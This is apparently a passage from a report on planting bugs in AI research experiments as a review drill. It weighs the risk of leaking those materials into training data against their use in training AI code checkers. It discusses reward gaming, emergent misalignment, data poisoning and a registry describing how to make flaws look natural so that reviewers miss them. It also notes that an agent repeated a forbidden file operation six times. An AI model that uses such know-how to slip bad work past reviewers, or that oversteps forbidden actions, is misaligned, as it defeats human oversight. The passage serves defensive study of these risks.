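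*Train Once, Answer All* found that leaked test questions made less difference as training continued. But *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, reports that filters meant to select good text can make a leak worse. Some of these filters rank benchmark questions very highly, so if a developer keeps only the top-ranked 5% of documents, a leaked question can become about 20 times as likely to appear in training. An altered package with working code and a clear write-up might also rank highly.

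Leaks into fine-tuning are more worrying, because the datasets are much smaller. If a laboratory fine-tunes an agent on all 3,000 experiments from one year, 5% of the training examples will contain planted bugs. *CANARY* (2026), which is unrelated to canary strings, mixed harmful examples into fine-tuning data. Checks of the model's output detected nothing until the harmful examples made up 7.5% of the data, while a method that examined the model's internal activity detected them at 1%. That method responds to harmful content, so it might not detect flawed experiments.

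Fine-tuning a model on nothing but flawed code can also change how it behaves outside coding. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class, which suggests that an explained bug is much safer to train on than an unexplained one. A drill's bugs would also be a small part of mostly honest work, whereas all 6,000 examples contained insecure code.

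Even descriptions of cheating can make models more likely to cheat. Anthropic researchers found this in another experiment from 2025, in which they trained models on invented documents that discussed AI models gaming their rewards without showing how to do it. Later training removed the most serious behaviour.

The registry may be more dangerous in training data than the altered packages. It describes how to make each flaw look natural and, combined with the drill's results, shows which flaws reviewers missed. An agent with an incentive to get bad work approved could use that information. The laboratory should keep the registry, the builder's instructions and the reveals out of every dataset used to train research agents.

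### Training AI checkers on planted bugs

The same records are useful for training an AI checker, because each planted bug comes with a sound version, a flawed version and an explanation of the difference. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that reviewed code, partly on planted bugs. People inserted the bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had just found it. CriticGPT also learned to criticise naturally occurring bugs, and people usually preferred its criticisms to ChatGPT's.

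Some later checkers learn from a stronger model instead. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained small critics on feedback written by Claude Opus 4.6 so they could guide larger coding agents mid-task. In one example, a trained critic detected that an agent was repeating a failing edit and suggested another method. The agent submitted a correct fix ten steps later.

Other checkers correct the code themselves. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a system for AI-run machine learning research in which a checker rewrites each training script before it runs. The checker fixed 14 bugs on its first use, including two in how the script evaluated the model. An earlier design sent descriptions of problems back to the research agent instead, and the agent repeated one forbidden file operation six times.

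Current checkers are already good at some of what a drill could teach them. One test in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* used 25 scientific results that were wrong in the same way in the report, the results file and the log, much as they would be if someone planted a bug and carefully reran the experiment. An automatic comparison of the files found none of the errors, but an AI auditor flagged 23. The auditor was much less accurate on scientific code. It read each program up to eight times and flagged 73% of the defective programs and 36% of the correct ones. Training a checker not to flag correct code may therefore help more than training it on more bugs.

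For that, the laboratory needs sound examples. Some of the auditor's apparent false alarms in that study had correctly identified defects in supposedly clean reports and datasets. If one of the drill's originals contains an error, training would penalise the checker for finding it, so the drill's clean controls are better examples than unaudited originals.

A checker could also learn to recognise the builder's habits instead of the bugs. Ebadian and colleagues warn that models trained on their benchmark may pick up superficial signs of how it was made. The team can test for this by running the checker on real errors from the expert audit and on bugs made by a different builder. The team should never train the checker on bugs it will later use for testing.

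The following conditions separate deliberate use from a leak.

| | Deliberate use | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The flawed version comes with the sound one and an explanation. | The flawed version looks like ordinary work. |
| What the model learns | To find the flaw | To produce work like it |
| Timing | After the reveal and the removal of working copies | At any time, even during the review |
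| Record | The registry lists every training run that used the bug. | Nobody knows which models are affected. |
| Reviewers' comments | Used only with the reviewers' permission | Used without their knowledge |

These conditions are hardest to meet when one model serves as both research agent and checker. Examples that teach it to find omitted controls also show it what a convincing omission looks like. The laboratory can train a separate copy as the checker and never use that copy to run experiments. If the laboratory needs a single model for both jobs, it should compare the experiments the model designs before and after the training to see whether the model has started making the errors it learned to find.
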